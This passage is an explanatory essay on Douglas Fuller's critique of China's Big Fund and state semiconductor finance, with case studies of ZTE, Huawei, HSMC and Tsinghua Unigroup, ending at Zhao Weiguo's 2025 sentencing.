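# Douglas Fuller's critique of China's state chip funds and failed semiconductor projects

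## Who is Douglas Fuller, and what is the Big Fund?

Douglas B. Fuller is a political scientist at Copenhagen Business School who studies how Chinese companies acquire technology, especially in semiconductors. The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, is the Chinese central government's main investment fund for the semiconductor industry. It has raised more than 686 billion yuan (roughly $96 billion) in three rounds since 2014. Fuller argues that such state finance adds factories and output more reliably than it improves technological ability.

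### Fuller's work

Fuller has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's degree in East Asian studies from Berkeley. His staff page at Copenhagen Business School lists earlier posts at City University of Hong Kong, Zhejiang University, King's College London, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and American University, and articles going back to 2003. He usually studies firms, asking who owns them, who funds them, and what they then learn to do.

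Fuller's best-known work, *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016), sets out to explain how a country with a "spectacularly inefficient financial system" still produced lively technology companies. It traces the difference between these companies and others to how each kind of firm gets its money. Fuller has also written about chips for *China Leadership Monitor*, an online journal on Chinese politics. Cutter's short author biography, *Douglas Fuller*, also mentions his blog, China Tech Tales.

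Two of Fuller's journal articles matter most for the Big Fund. *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (Fuller 2021), written in Hong Kong, examines how Beijing responded when Washington cut the telecoms company Huawei off from American chip technology. Fuller expected the new Biden administration to hold those controls steady or loosen them, but in October 2022 it widened them sharply. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller 2023), written in Copenhagen, deals with the aftermath. Both articles rely on interviews with industry people he does not name, and much of the market data in the second comes from an investment bank's report that he had to keep anonymous. These sources give him information few academics see, but outsiders can't easily check it.

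### How a chip gets made

Engineers design chips using specialised software, called electronic design automation (EDA), to turn an idea for a circuit into a code file that serves as the blueprint. Some companies, including Huawei and Qualcomm, only design chips and send the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry in the world, and SMIC is the largest in China.

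The foundry works in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. One machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer (deposition), another uses light to print the circuit pattern (lithography), and a third removes the material that the pattern marks as unwanted (etching). Other machines clean, heat and polish the wafer, or implant chemicals that change how it conducts electricity. Fuller wrote in 2021 that this cycle repeats fifty or more times, and in 2023 that advanced chips often need hundreds of repetitions. In the last stage, assembly and testing, workers and machines package each finished piece of silicon so it can connect to other components, and check that it works.

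A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced generation with finer circuitry. Fuller describes a nanometre as about one ten-thousandth of the thickness of household plastic wrap. The node number is now more a label than a measurement of any one part of the chip.

Fabs are expensive because of their machines, which the industry calls capital equipment. The trade association SEMI forecasts that world spending on equipment for fabs that use 300mm wafers, the large size that newer plants run, will reach $149 billion in 2026 (Evertiq, *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029*, 2026). TSMC alone planned to invest $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021. Fabs also take a long time to build. A new plant in Singapore needed 22 months of construction before it processed a first sample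 lot (Evertiq, *VSMC opens its first 12-inch fab in Tampines, Singapore*, 2026), which is still some way from full production.

Whether a fab makes money depends on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. If a chip goes through 500 steps and each step ruins one chip in a thousand, only about 61 per cent of the chips survive. If each step ruins one in ten thousand, the figure rises to 95 per cent. Engineers raise the yield over years by measuring everything, finding the faulty steps and correcting them, with help from equipment makers who have seen the same faults in other fabs. This is why fab managers are wary of untried machines. By one estimate that Fuller cites, a Chinese tool would have to promise a yield at least 10 per cent better before customers would drop an established supplier. A government can pay for a building and its machines within a couple of years, but learning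 to run them well takes longer.

### The fund and its three phases

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a guideline for the chip industry in 2014. According to Tiffert in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, its goals included mastering nodes down to 16–14nm and building strong domestic companies in design, packaging, equipment and materials. To pay for this, the State Council proposed a national investment fund, tax relief and other financing. The Ministry of Finance set up the fund the same year.

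The fund buys shares rather than giving grants. It usually takes a minority stake, either in a chip company or in a subsidiary that will own a particular fab. The company never has to repay the money, and the fund gains or loses along with the other shareholders. Stakes vary widely in size. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Big Fund*, an archive of headlines from the Taiwanese trade newspaper, records a holding of 5.88 per cent in the start-up Tsing Micro in 2023, while Tom's Hardware's *Big Fund* lists a $1 billion investment in the Shanghai foundry HLMC. Counting indirect holdings, the fund has shares in some 3,000 companies, according to Sayari, a firm that sells corporate ownership data. The fund can also act like an ordinary large shareholder. DIGITIMES reported that it recommended Liu Xunfeng to SMIC and that it has reduced some of its holdings.

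The money has come in three phases.

| Phase | Date | Size in yuan | Size in dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2014 | about 138 billion | about $20 billion |
| Two | October 2019 | 204.2 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Three | 24 May 2024 | 344 billion | $47.5 billion |

Published figures for these phases disagree, so the first row needs explaining. The total of 686 billion yuan comes from *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China. Subtracting phases two and three leaves about 138 billion for phase one. A *Wall Street Journal* report, reposted on an industry forum as *China sets up new 29 billion semiconductor fund*, put phase two about $9 billion above the 2014 fund. That implies about $20 billion for phase one, or 141 billion yuan at the report's exchange rate. The "roughly 100 billion yuan" for phase one in Gao (2024), *Beijing answers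 Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III*, is therefore too low, and phase two was about 50% larger than phase one, not more than double its size as that figure would imply. The MERICS timeline also overstates phases two and three tenfold, at 2 trillion and 3.4 trillion yuan, though its euro figures are right. Tiffert's $32 billion for phase two is consistent with 204.2 billion yuan at the exchange rate of late 2021.

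Most of the money in phase one went into fabs. Equipment and materials got 4.2 per cent, a share Fuller calls paltry, and phase two moved significant sums towards them. Fuller wrote in 2023 that Beijing had announced a third round of $143 billion and then scaled it back, citing the cost of the pandemic, and he suspected that the retreat might be a feint. The phase three fund that appeared six months later was a third of that size. Its largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance, and state banks such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China also invested. The "central" fund is partly local, because investment firms that belong to the city governments of Shenzhen and Beijing put in money too.

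These sums are large, but less overwhelming than they sound. All three phases together come to a little under two-thirds of what the world's chipmakers are expected to spend on 300mm equipment in 2026 alone. Bork's *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* gives phase three a 15-year horizon, or about $3 billion a year.

### Other state money

Local governments also run their own investment funds, and Fuller points out in a footnote that these had more money than the Big Fund during phase one. According to Tiffert, the Shanghai city government set aside $50 billion in financing for a local chip cluster in 2021. That is about as much as the first two phases of the Big Fund combined.

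Local funds buy shares, as the Big Fund does, but their aims differ. The Big Fund exists to make China less dependent on foreign chips. Tiffert writes that provinces and cities wanted lower risk and better returns, so they commonly chose foreign companies with proven technology over Chinese ones. Provinces and cities also control resources that the Big Fund doesn't, such as cheap land.

Companies have to repay bank loans, so the state helps them through easy terms and perhaps through what happens when they can't pay. Tiffert reports an estimate that cheap loans to the industry may exceed $50 billion. Tax breaks leave the least to officials' judgement, since any company that meets the conditions can claim them, but a break on profits is worth little to a new fab with no profits. In 2020 the State Council offered conditional tax breaks to chipmakers working below 28nm and, for the first time,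 to makers of chip equipment. It also called on local governments to give equipment priority.

Local officials watch where the central government puts its money, so Fuller expected that local funds would probably follow in proportion when the Big Fund's second phase moved towards equipment and design software.

A March 2020 newspaper headline that Fuller cites gave one trillion yuan as the hoped-for amount that phase two would bring into the industry. Phase two itself was 204.2 billion, so each yuan from the Big Fund would have to attract about four more from elsewhere. Suppose the Big Fund buys 2 billion yuan of shares in a company that wants to build a 10 billion yuan fab. The city government takes this as a sign that Beijing approves, and its investment arm puts in 3 billion. State banks, seeing two government shareholders, lend the remaining 5 billion. If the fab fails, the Big Fund loses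 at most 2 billion, and the city and the banks could lose up to 8 billion between them.

The split between city and banks in this calculation is invented, and the trillion is what a newspaper hoped for, not a count of money that arrived. The calculation also doesn't show that local money would have stayed away without the Big Fund. Local investors sometimes go ahead without it. When the memory-chip maker YMTC registered a new $2.9 billion project in September 2025, state investors from its home province of Hubei put in money, and DIGITIMES noted that the Big Fund was absent. Still, the calculation shows why the Big Fund's own accounts are a poor guide to how much public money is at risk in a given project.

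### The picture in late 2026

Phase three began with narrowly targeted investments. The fund made its first phase-three investment in a chip-equipment company, a unit of the toolmaker Piotech, in September 2025, and backed a maker of humanoid robots in March 2026. By November 2026, DIGITIMES was reporting a turn towards equipment acquisitions and 12-inch (300mm) fabs. This is a return to big factories, the main business of phase one.

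Cao (2026) reported in June that the fund had also moved up to become the third-largest shareholder in the foundry SMIC. SMIC issued new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to five investors, including the Big Fund, in exchange for their combined 49 per cent of its Beijing subsidiary SMNC. That price valued the whole subsidiary at about 83 billion yuan. The deal was the largest merger or acquisition ever on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, but it gave SMIC no new cash to build with because it was a share swap.

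New money is coming from smaller funds known as "patient capital". Xu Siwei, the chairman of a state investment firm, used the phrase in a Communist Party journal to mean long-term investment that accepts more risk and slower returns, according to Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*. In July the state-backed insurer China Life announced a chip fund of 5 billion yuan, of which 4.999 billion is its own money, according to Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*.

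Chip companies are setting up such funds as well. Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*, described a 3.91 billion yuan fund in June. The memory-chip maker CXMT leads it with 30 per cent, an investment fund of the Shanghai government has 20 per cent, and an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba has about 10 per cent, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. A third fund, of 2.5 billion yuan, followed in October. Three listed chip companies supplied just under half of it, and state investors from Shanghai and nearby Kunshan supplied another 27 per cent, according to Eastmoney's *三家科创板上市半导体公司+沪昆两地国资 组建25亿元私募股权投资基金* (2026).

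Together these three funds hold about 11 billion yuan, some 3 per cent of phase three, so they hardly change the total. Their mix of investors is more interesting, because commercial companies now invest alongside city governments in funds that look private on paper, while private investors elsewhere in Chinese technology have been pulling back. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the money committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to data in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

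## Why does Fuller think state money produces weak chip firms?

In Fuller's account, the Chinese state steers cheap money and ready customers towards favoured firms, most of them state-owned. These firms can count on more help if they get into trouble, so they have less reason to do the slow, expensive work of learning to make better chips. Companies that raise money abroad and compete with foreign rivals can't count on such help, and Fuller finds that they achieve more with fewer resources.

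Fuller's argument goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Creating Ladders out of Chains* (2005), and he set it out in full in *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*. The book draws on 499 interviews over 15 years, according to the ChinaTalk podcast episode *How China Can Take Over Tech*, in which he discussed it. Interviews are good evidence of how managers make decisions but weaker evidence of how much one kind of firm outperforms another, because the researcher chooses which firms to follow.

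### From cheap money to weak skills

In a later book chapter, *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, Fuller (2019) described policies that channel investment funds, imported technology and demand for products towards domestic firms, mostly state-owned ones. Brandt and Rawski (2019), who edited the volume, *Policy, Regulation, and Innovation in China's Electricity and Telecom Industries*, cite an estimate that cheap interest alone is worth at least 250 billion to 330 billion yuan a year to state firms across all industries, which is close to the size of the Big Fund's entire third phase. In an interview, Georgetown University's *Chinese Technology and the U.S.-China Relationship with Douglas Fuller*, Fuller added that officials also take over promising companies and turn them into state-owned ones. He thought this had got much worse under Xi Jinping.

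A firm has a soft budget constraint when it expects the state to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term to describe factories under socialism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chipmaker could cut its chance of failing from 50 to 20 per cent by spending 100 million yuan on extra engineers, and that failure would mean a loss of 1 billion yuan. If the owners bear the whole loss, hiring the engineers reduces their expected losses by 300 million yuan, so they do it. If they expect the state to absorb 80 per cent of the loss, hiring saves them only 60 million, which is less than the engineers cost, so they don't. This can happen without corruption, and even if the state never pays out, as long as the owners expect it to.

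Guaranteed customers can have a similar effect. Brandt and Rawski give the example of Pinggao and Xuji, two well-regarded makers of electrical equipment that the utility State Grid bought in 2009. An industry source reported that their quality and service dropped abruptly afterwards, apparently because both firms now thought their sales were safe. This is one source's account of a different industry, but it is useful because the main change was in the firms' relationship with their customer.

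Fuller told Georgetown University that Chinese officials tend to keep buying from the same firms, or lack good standards for choosing suppliers. He acknowledged that state purchasing may have worked in young industries that mainly needed to grow, such as wind turbines. But he thought China had advanced faster in sectors where the government let in all companies, whether foreign, private or state-owned.

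Broader industry data fit this argument. Brandt and Rawski report that between 1998 and 2007 productivity (output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials) rose by an average of 20.8 per cent in sectors where state-owned firms produced less than half the output, and fell by 11.7 per cent in sectors where they produced most of it. This doesn't prove that state ownership caused the gap, since a government may keep the industries that private investors don't want. Brandt and Rawski also couldn't separate out chipmakers in their data.

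### Three groups of firms

The 2019 chapter divides the chip industry into purely domestic manufacturers, the Chinese operations of multinationals, and hybrid firms, which are based in China but have offshore ownership and financing.

Fuller found that state-owned domestic manufacturers had generally failed to generate "technological dynamism" despite strong government backing. According to the USC US-China Institute's summary of the book, China's financial system smothers favoured firms with support and gives most private domestic firms too little to improve their technology. In the invented example, a private chipmaker would gain from hiring the engineers but couldn't borrow the 100 million yuan to pay them.

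It is hard to blame state ownership alone for the weakness of Huada Empyrean, which makes chip-design software. In 2021 it was the only Chinese company whose tools covered the whole design process, though only for some analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound. Industry insiders told Fuller they doubted that Huada, held back by its past as an old state-run company, could compete with the three American-based leaders. They had even less hope for the smaller Chinese start-ups. Chinese suppliers together sold $77 million of design software in 2019, about a tenth of their home market. The two largest American companies each put 30 per cent or more of their revenue into research and development, which would make it hard for any newcomer to compete, whoever owned it.

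Multinationals have enough money and no soft budget constraint, but the book says they are not committed enough to China's development. They may hire the engineers and put them to work in another country. Their fabs in China still count towards Chinese output. China had 12 to 13 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity when Fuller wrote in 2021, and foreign companies owned much of it.

By 2019 Fuller thought that only the hybrids, the "hidden dragons" of the book's title, had delivered substantial technological advance. The best-known example is the foundry SMIC. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, an American citizen founded it, Taiwanese engineers mostly led it, and Silicon Valley venture capital supported it. The same article credits hybrids with financial discipline because they answer to offshore investors, who can refuse to put in more money. Fuller draws a wider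 lesson that globalisation can be an alternative to good institutions at home, since foreign investment in effect lets a Chinese company rely on another country's financial system.

"Substantial" is relative here. According to Brandt and Rawski's summary of the chapter, leading Chinese firms had reached "intermediate" ability in two large segments, foundry work and the image sensors used in cameras. In other segments, the available information suggested relatively low ability, and rising output had led to few overseas sales. Figures Fuller cited in 2021 illustrate this intermediate level. SMIC's most advanced process was 14nm, and only a tenth of its production was at 28nm or below, while TSMC was already mass-producing 5nm chips. Fuller is therefore claiming that hybrids did better than state-owned firms, not that they had caught up with the leaders.

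In the chapter, Fuller also predicted that the industry would keep expanding with low financial returns and limited improvement in quality, because policy still lavished resources on state-owned firms and limited the room for hybrids and private companies. His later statistical work, which Georgetown University's *Assessing the Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policy* summarises, was consistent with this prediction.

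### ZTE and Huawei

Fuller compares China's two big makers of telecoms equipment, ZTE and Huawei, both of which could have lived comfortably on state orders. He told ChinaTalk that ZTE was happy to rely much more than Huawei on the Chinese market. When ZTE went abroad, it used subsidised China Development Bank loans to sell in African countries where prices were too low to interest the leading foreign firms. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, looked for foreign contracts very early, at high risk, because he wanted the company to improve by competing against the best.

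Fuller judges that ZTE then trailed Huawei, technologically and commercially, for almost all of the next two decades. Huawei built a formidable chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, while ZTE went on depending on foreign chips. That dependence put ZTE's survival in doubt in April 2018, when Washington cut it off from American technology for breaking a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban ended in July. In May 2019 Washington added Huawei to the Entity List, the American register of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled technology. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them until Washington rewrote the rules in 2020 to stop it.

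The comparison between Huawei and ZTE isn't a clean natural experiment, because the two firms faced different sanctions. Fuller says Huawei held out partly because of its greater ability and partly because of a loophole in the Entity List. He also notes in a footnote that ZTE was under a denial order, which takes away all export privileges for controlled goods, whereas the Entity List leaves room for licences. Some of ZTE's distress in 2018 therefore came from the harsher order.

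Huawei had state help too. Its customers in China included state-owned phone networks, and by 2021 the government was supporting its plan for a fab without American machines, to be run by the state-owned Shanghai IC R&D Center. The fab came too late to explain how Huawei got good at designing chips, but the home market could help explain it. Brandt and Rawski write that Huawei honed its abilities first in China's smaller cities and then in Africa, which seems similar to ZTE's path. But Huawei went on to sell in rich countries such as Britain and Australia, while Fuller described ZTE to Georgetown University as the cheap alternative, without much presence in advanced markets.

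If both Huawei and ZTE had state support, that support alone can't explain why only Huawei became excellent. A more defensible version of Fuller's argument is that state help weakens a company when it replaces demanding customers. Even this version doesn't easily explain Huawei, a private Chinese company without the offshore owners of a hybrid. Fuller told ChinaTalk that its founder, Ren, had turned away from the "rational incentive structures" that favoured living off state orders. So the incentives explain ZTE well, but Fuller needs an unusual founder to explain Huawei. He does acknowledge Huawei's ability. When it put a 7nm chip in a phone in 2023, he told Kuo (2023), in *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry*, that its chip design arm, HiSilicon, was already known to be very capable.

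### Where the Big Fund's first money went

Fuller's specific criticism of the Big Fund concerns the small share of phase one, 4.2 per cent, that went to equipment and materials. The fund spread this money over 14 firms, according to figures he takes from a 2020 work by Li and He. Phase one totalled about 138 billion yuan, so the share was about 5.8 billion yuan, or roughly 414 million yuan (about $60 million) per firm if divided evenly.

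The money that went into fabs did little for Chinese toolmakers either. Fuller reports that they accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of spending on chip equipment in China in 2018, and that most of their machines were used to make solar panels and flat-panel displays or to assemble and test chips. A new fab therefore bought mostly foreign machines. State money can raise output in this way without raising domestic ability by much, even when firms are well managed.

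Building fabs first and backing toolmakers later may have been sensible. As Fuller points out, foreign technology was easy to buy, and Chinese alternatives were worse and more expensive in the short term. Toolmakers also need fabs to sell to. In *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) interpret Chinese policy as an effort to link industries so that established ones provide the first market for new ones, which could make this order reasonable. They agree with Fuller that favoured firms get preferential access to state-controlled resources, but they also describe officials matching suppliers with buyers and companies with research institutes.

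The timing suggests that Beijing had not planned its shift toward chip equipment and design software. In June 2018 the United States put 25 per cent tariffs on Chinese chips while ZTE was at risk of collapse, and Fuller notes that China didn't respond with a new push for independence in chips. It put more resources into equipment and design software only after the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019. The Big Fund then invested 20 times as much in the design-software company Giga-da as it had earlier put into Huada Empyrean, and it planned to concentrate its equipment money on fewer targets.

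A government can fix this problem by moving the money, as phase two set out to do. The soft budget constraint is harder to fix, because a toolmaker that expects a rescue has as little reason to improve as a fab that expects one.

### How well do the categories hold up?

SMIC is the most important hybrid firm in Fuller's argument, but it has since moved out of that category. Economics Observatory's *What's happening in China's semiconductor industry* lists it as a state-owned enterprise, alongside Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker YMTC, and the Big Fund is now one of its shareholders. SMIC also had state help early on. Tiffert names it and the state-owned Hua Hong among the main beneficiaries of the growing state incentives and protectionist local purchasing of the 2000s. Because SMIC had foreign investors and state support at the same time, we can't tell which of them caused its progress.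 Its later record is a better test, because if Fuller is right, SMIC should have learned more slowly as the state's role grew.

Venture capitalists also try to pick companies that will succeed. If they're good at it, hybrids will outperform state-owned firms even if offshore money does nothing to improve a company's behaviour. The book makes this problem worse by defining hybrids as firms with ethnic Chinese management and foreign finance that remain committed to improving China's technology. A firm that took foreign money and lost interest in China might not count as a hybrid. Interviews can help if managers describe investors forcing them to change course, but they can't show what the same firm would have done with state money.

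The display-panel maker BOE is a counterexample from a neighbouring industry. According to Brandt and Rawski, local governments put up most of the investment in four of its five plants. They also quote a 2018 description of BOE as the only Chinese display company supplying Apple, a notoriously fussy customer. State money evidently didn't stop BOE from learning, but the case does fit the weaker version of Fuller's argument because Apple is so demanding.

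Brandt and Rawski count the chip effort as a failure up to 2019, but they warn against judging it only by the waste. They write that innovation always wastes money and that a failed project can leave behind skills that make a later one possible. This is a problem for Fuller's method of comparing firms, because engineers trained at a bad state-owned firm may do their best work elsewhere.

More recent writers give the state more credit. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* says the Big Fund was instrumental in shaping the industry and that its first phase supported national champions along the supply chain. IGCC's *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* emphasises competition and decentralisation in Chinese policy more than subsidies. Fuller also thinks competition makes firms improve, so he and these writers disagree mostly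 about whether Chinese policy creates competition or protects firms from it.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

State support for chips hasn't always ended badly in East Asia. *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry* (Harjani, 2024), a working paper from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, builds on Fuller's book to compare China with three neighbours that had mastered advanced chips. Harjani argues that the balance between state and private involvement explains their different results, and that China's state-dominated system gives too much support to paper tigers, firms with big reputations but little technology.

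He explains this with "fragmented authoritarianism", an idea from the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Beijing sets a goal, but the ministries and local governments that carry it out change it to suit their own interests. According to Fuller's book, local officials have a motive to do this because the political system rewards them for investment and growth and gives them little reason to care about long-term upgrading. Harjani, not Fuller, cites the collapses of Tsinghua Unigroup and HSMC as evidence.

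| | Harjani's classification | Share of world chip sales, 2021 | Share of value added, 2021 | State investment, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | state-dominated | 7% | 11% | $35.2 billion |
| Japan | state-dominated | 9% | 13% | $1.84 billion |
| South Korea | private-sector dominated | 21% | 16% | $2.0 billion |
| Taiwan | mixed | 8% | 10% | $14 billion |

Harjani classes Japan with China as state-dominated, yet Japan had 27 per cent of the world market for chip equipment in 2021 and led the world in materials. He replies that Japanese companies and research institutes have a large say in how the state carries out its plans. Eight large firms each put 1 billion yen into the new chipmaker Rapidus. But the state put in 70 billion, and if the quality of private involvement decides the outcome, "state-dominated" is the wrong label for the cause. South Korea and Taiwan also began with state-led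 industries, which suggests that a state can help start a chip industry if it later lets companies take the lead.

The investment figures are weaker evidence than they seem. By the same count, Chinese state investment rose from only $0.95 billion in 2018 to $31.1 billion in 2019, so most of this money was too recent to have affected market shares in 2021. The shares also measure size rather than skill, so Taiwan, the home of TSMC, looks no stronger than China.

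Harjani explains more convincingly why chips might be harder for the Chinese system than cars, which it has done well in. Chip technology advances so quickly that a company which buys last year's process soon falls behind again, and officials who reward visible investment will keep paying for such purchases. He took Beijing's retreat from the $143 billion package in early 2023 as a sign that it might be changing its approach, but phase three came five weeks after his paper was published.

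## What happened at HSMC and Tsinghua Unigroup, and do they fit his argument?

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) was a start-up that planned to build an advanced fab in Wuhan, in central China. Tsinghua Unigroup was a chip conglomerate linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing. In one week of November 2020, Unigroup defaulted on a bond and news broke that local authorities had taken over HSMC (Elegant, 2020).

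No comment by Fuller on either collapse has turned up. He named neither company in his article of 1 March 2021, published in the week that HSMC's last employees had to leave, and he didn't mention them to Georgetown University either. His closest remark came in October 2023, when he told Kuo that government support for Chinese chips was "a double-edged sword". He said it had encouraged officials to interfere in how firms are run and had steered capital by measures other than performance. Any match between his theory and these two companies is therefore an inference rather than his stated judgement.

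### How HSMC rose and fell

The fullest account of HSMC is an investigation published in January 2021 by Qiu Xiaofen and Su Jianxun, two journalists at the Chinese business site 36Kr. It has two English versions, Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* and Gan's *Out of bargaining chips*. Since both come from the same reporting, neither independently confirms the other.

The man who thought up HSMC called himself Cao Shan. According to 36Kr, his real name was Bao Enbao, he had only a primary-school education, and his business cards presented him as a vice-president of TSMC or of a nonexistent New York office of the computer maker Acer. He failed to find a government partner in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu or Nanjing, then tried Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan. Another Wuhan district had already attracted the memory-chip maker YMTC, and Dongxihu wanted a chip cluster of its own.

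They set up HSMC in November 2017. Cao's company took 90 per cent and promised 1.8 billion yuan, which it reportedly never paid. The district took 10 per cent for 200 million. Cao's two partners, Long Wei and Li Xueyan, had no experience in chips either. Li had distributed soju, run a restaurant and sold traditional medicine.

Cao announced that HSMC would make chips at every node from 90nm to 7nm, though no mainland company had yet brought a 7nm chip to market. When an employee asked why he wanted to attempt advanced chips before mastering simpler ones, he replied that a company making 65nm chips would be worth 8 billion yuan and one making 14nm chips 120 billion. The district paid in about 8 billion yuan in January and March 2019.

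HSMC then hired people who did know how to make chips. It used a dealer in second-hand chip machines as a recruiter and reportedly offered a commission of 1 million yuan for recruiting Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's former head of research and development. Chiang became chief executive in the summer of 2019, and the staff grew to more than 400. His reputation helped persuade ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, to sell HSMC an advanced machine. ASML's assessors reportedly called his engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China.

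By then, even a careful official could have found much at HSMC that was real. But the district can't use Chiang's reputation to excuse paying the first 8 billion yuan, because it did so before he arrived.

The new engineers found a factory with an uneven floor and a ceiling too low for the lithography machine. Cao had saved time by using drawings of an old plant, which was TSMC's according to Boyd and SMIC's according to Gan. The main contractor, Torch, had never built a chip plant. In May 2019 it transferred 435 million yuan to HSMC, apparently from a bank loan it had guaranteed on HSMC's behalf, and it later had trouble getting paid for its work. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) adds that a local court suspended HSMC's right to use its land in late 2019, in a dispute with an engineering firm, and that this stopped construction.

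HSMC held a welcoming ceremony for the ASML machine on 22 December 2019. Within a month it had mortgaged the machine to a local bank for 580 million yuan, and the mortgage papers described it as not yet used. Two days later, construction workers stormed the district government's offices over 50 million yuan in unpaid wages. Chiang resigned in June 2020. He told Patterson (2020), in *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash, Ex-CEO Says*, that he was surprised when investors ran short of cash.

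The district admitted to a large funding gap in late July, and in November a company it owned took full control of HSMC. Officials hoped for a while to revive the project with outside investors, but in February 2021 HSMC gave up and asked its more than 240 remaining employees to resign. It had never produced a chip, according to *China's semiconductors* (Zhang, 2021).

### Where the money went

The 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) in most headlines was the amount HSMC planned to spend, with 52 billion for a first stage and 76 billion for a second. A local government report, which Caixin cites, found that 112.3 billion of this never arrived, which leaves 15.7 billion, or about an eighth of the plan. City planning records that 36Kr obtained give a similar figure, putting HSMC's total investment at 15.3 billion by the end of 2019.

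Much less than that seems to have gone into the factory. 36Kr estimated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan after paying its contractors, yet by July 2020 it had little more than 10 million. If we add the mortgage on the machine and a 700 million yuan loan that Torch took out for HSMC, the estimate implies real costs of only about 4 billion.

The missing sum could be smaller than estimated, because the estimate assumes that all 15.3 billion arrived as cash, and an official total for "investment" may include other things. 36Kr traced one way money left the company, though those payments can't account for billions. A consulting firm run by Li's brother paid engineers to write up their former employers' technology and sold the results to HSMC, which recorded the cost as technology licensing.

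None of these reports mentions a court convicting HSMC's founders, so the evidence for calling HSMC a fraud comes from journalism. Zhang wrote in March 2021 that the founders had disappeared, while Gan repeated a report that Cao was still running a dozen other chip projects.

HSMC apparently never received national funding. Caixin's English sentence on this is garbled, but it seems to mean that HSMC missed the national listing that would have made it eligible because it hadn't finished the land purchases and environmental reports for its second stage. This fits Boyd's account, which traces the first 8 billion yuan entirely to the district. The Big Fund doesn't appear among HSMC's investors, so HSMC is poor evidence against it.

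### How Unigroup borrowed its way to default

The Big Fund was much more involved in Tsinghua Unigroup. Tsinghua University's investment arm controlled the company, making it a state-owned firm. Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned much of the rest through a private company called Beijing Jiankun. Zhao had herded goats as a child and made an early fortune in coal and property, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Purges That Upended China's Semiconductor Industry*.

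Zhao built the group mainly by buying companies. *Microchip Magnate Retires, Citing Heavy Workload* (Yang, 2018) reports that he spent nearly 100 billion yuan on about 20 of them from 2013 to early 2018. A $23 billion bid for Micron, the American memory-chip maker, collapsed in 2015 over national security concerns. The machine-written summary attached to *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025) lists completed purchases, including the phone-chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA for 16.2 billion yuan, 51 per cent of the business-technology company H3C for $2.5 billion, and the French chip-connector maker Linxens for 2.27 billion euros. Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019.

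Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had doubts about Unigroup early on. He told China Daily (2015) that it had invested in too many companies to combine their resources easily, and that it had often bought only a minority stake, which wasn't enough to get access to a foreign company's core technology.

The state kept lending to and investing in Tsinghua Unigroup anyway. In 2017 the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to provide up to 100 billion yuan, and the Big Fund's manager, Sino IC Capital, up to 50 billion (Liu 2017, *CDB, Sino IC Capital commit $22b to Tsinghua Unigroup*). The China Project's *Mayhem in China's semiconductor industry as 'chips madmen' are arrested* puts the fund's actual investment from 2018 to 2021 at more than 54.5 billion yuan. That is about two-fifths of the fund's first phase, so it probably includes money for subsidiaries such as YMTC.

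Unigroup was vulnerable because it used short-term debt to pay for long-term projects. If a fab takes eight years to earn back its cost and the company pays for it with three-year bonds, the company has to sell new bonds at least twice to repay the old ones. If investors refuse to buy them, it defaults, even if the fab is a good one. Investors kept buying Unigroup's bonds while they believed Tsinghua University would support the company. In 2018 Tsinghua began to sell its stake as part of a wider reform. Unigroup could not issue new bonds from March 2019, and it defaulted in November 2020.

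Unigroup's bankruptcy restructuring began in July 2021. Two linked investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, offered 60 billion yuan to pay creditors, who were owed more than 100 billion, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Zhao objected that the deal would lose 74.3 billion yuan of state assets and undervalued YMTC, according to the news site Verdict. His objection failed, and in July 2022 he and the university gave up their entire stakes.

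### The graft cases

Investigators detained Zhao five days after the new owners took over. On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve. This normally means life in prison, because the prisoner is executed only if he commits further crimes during the reprieve, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

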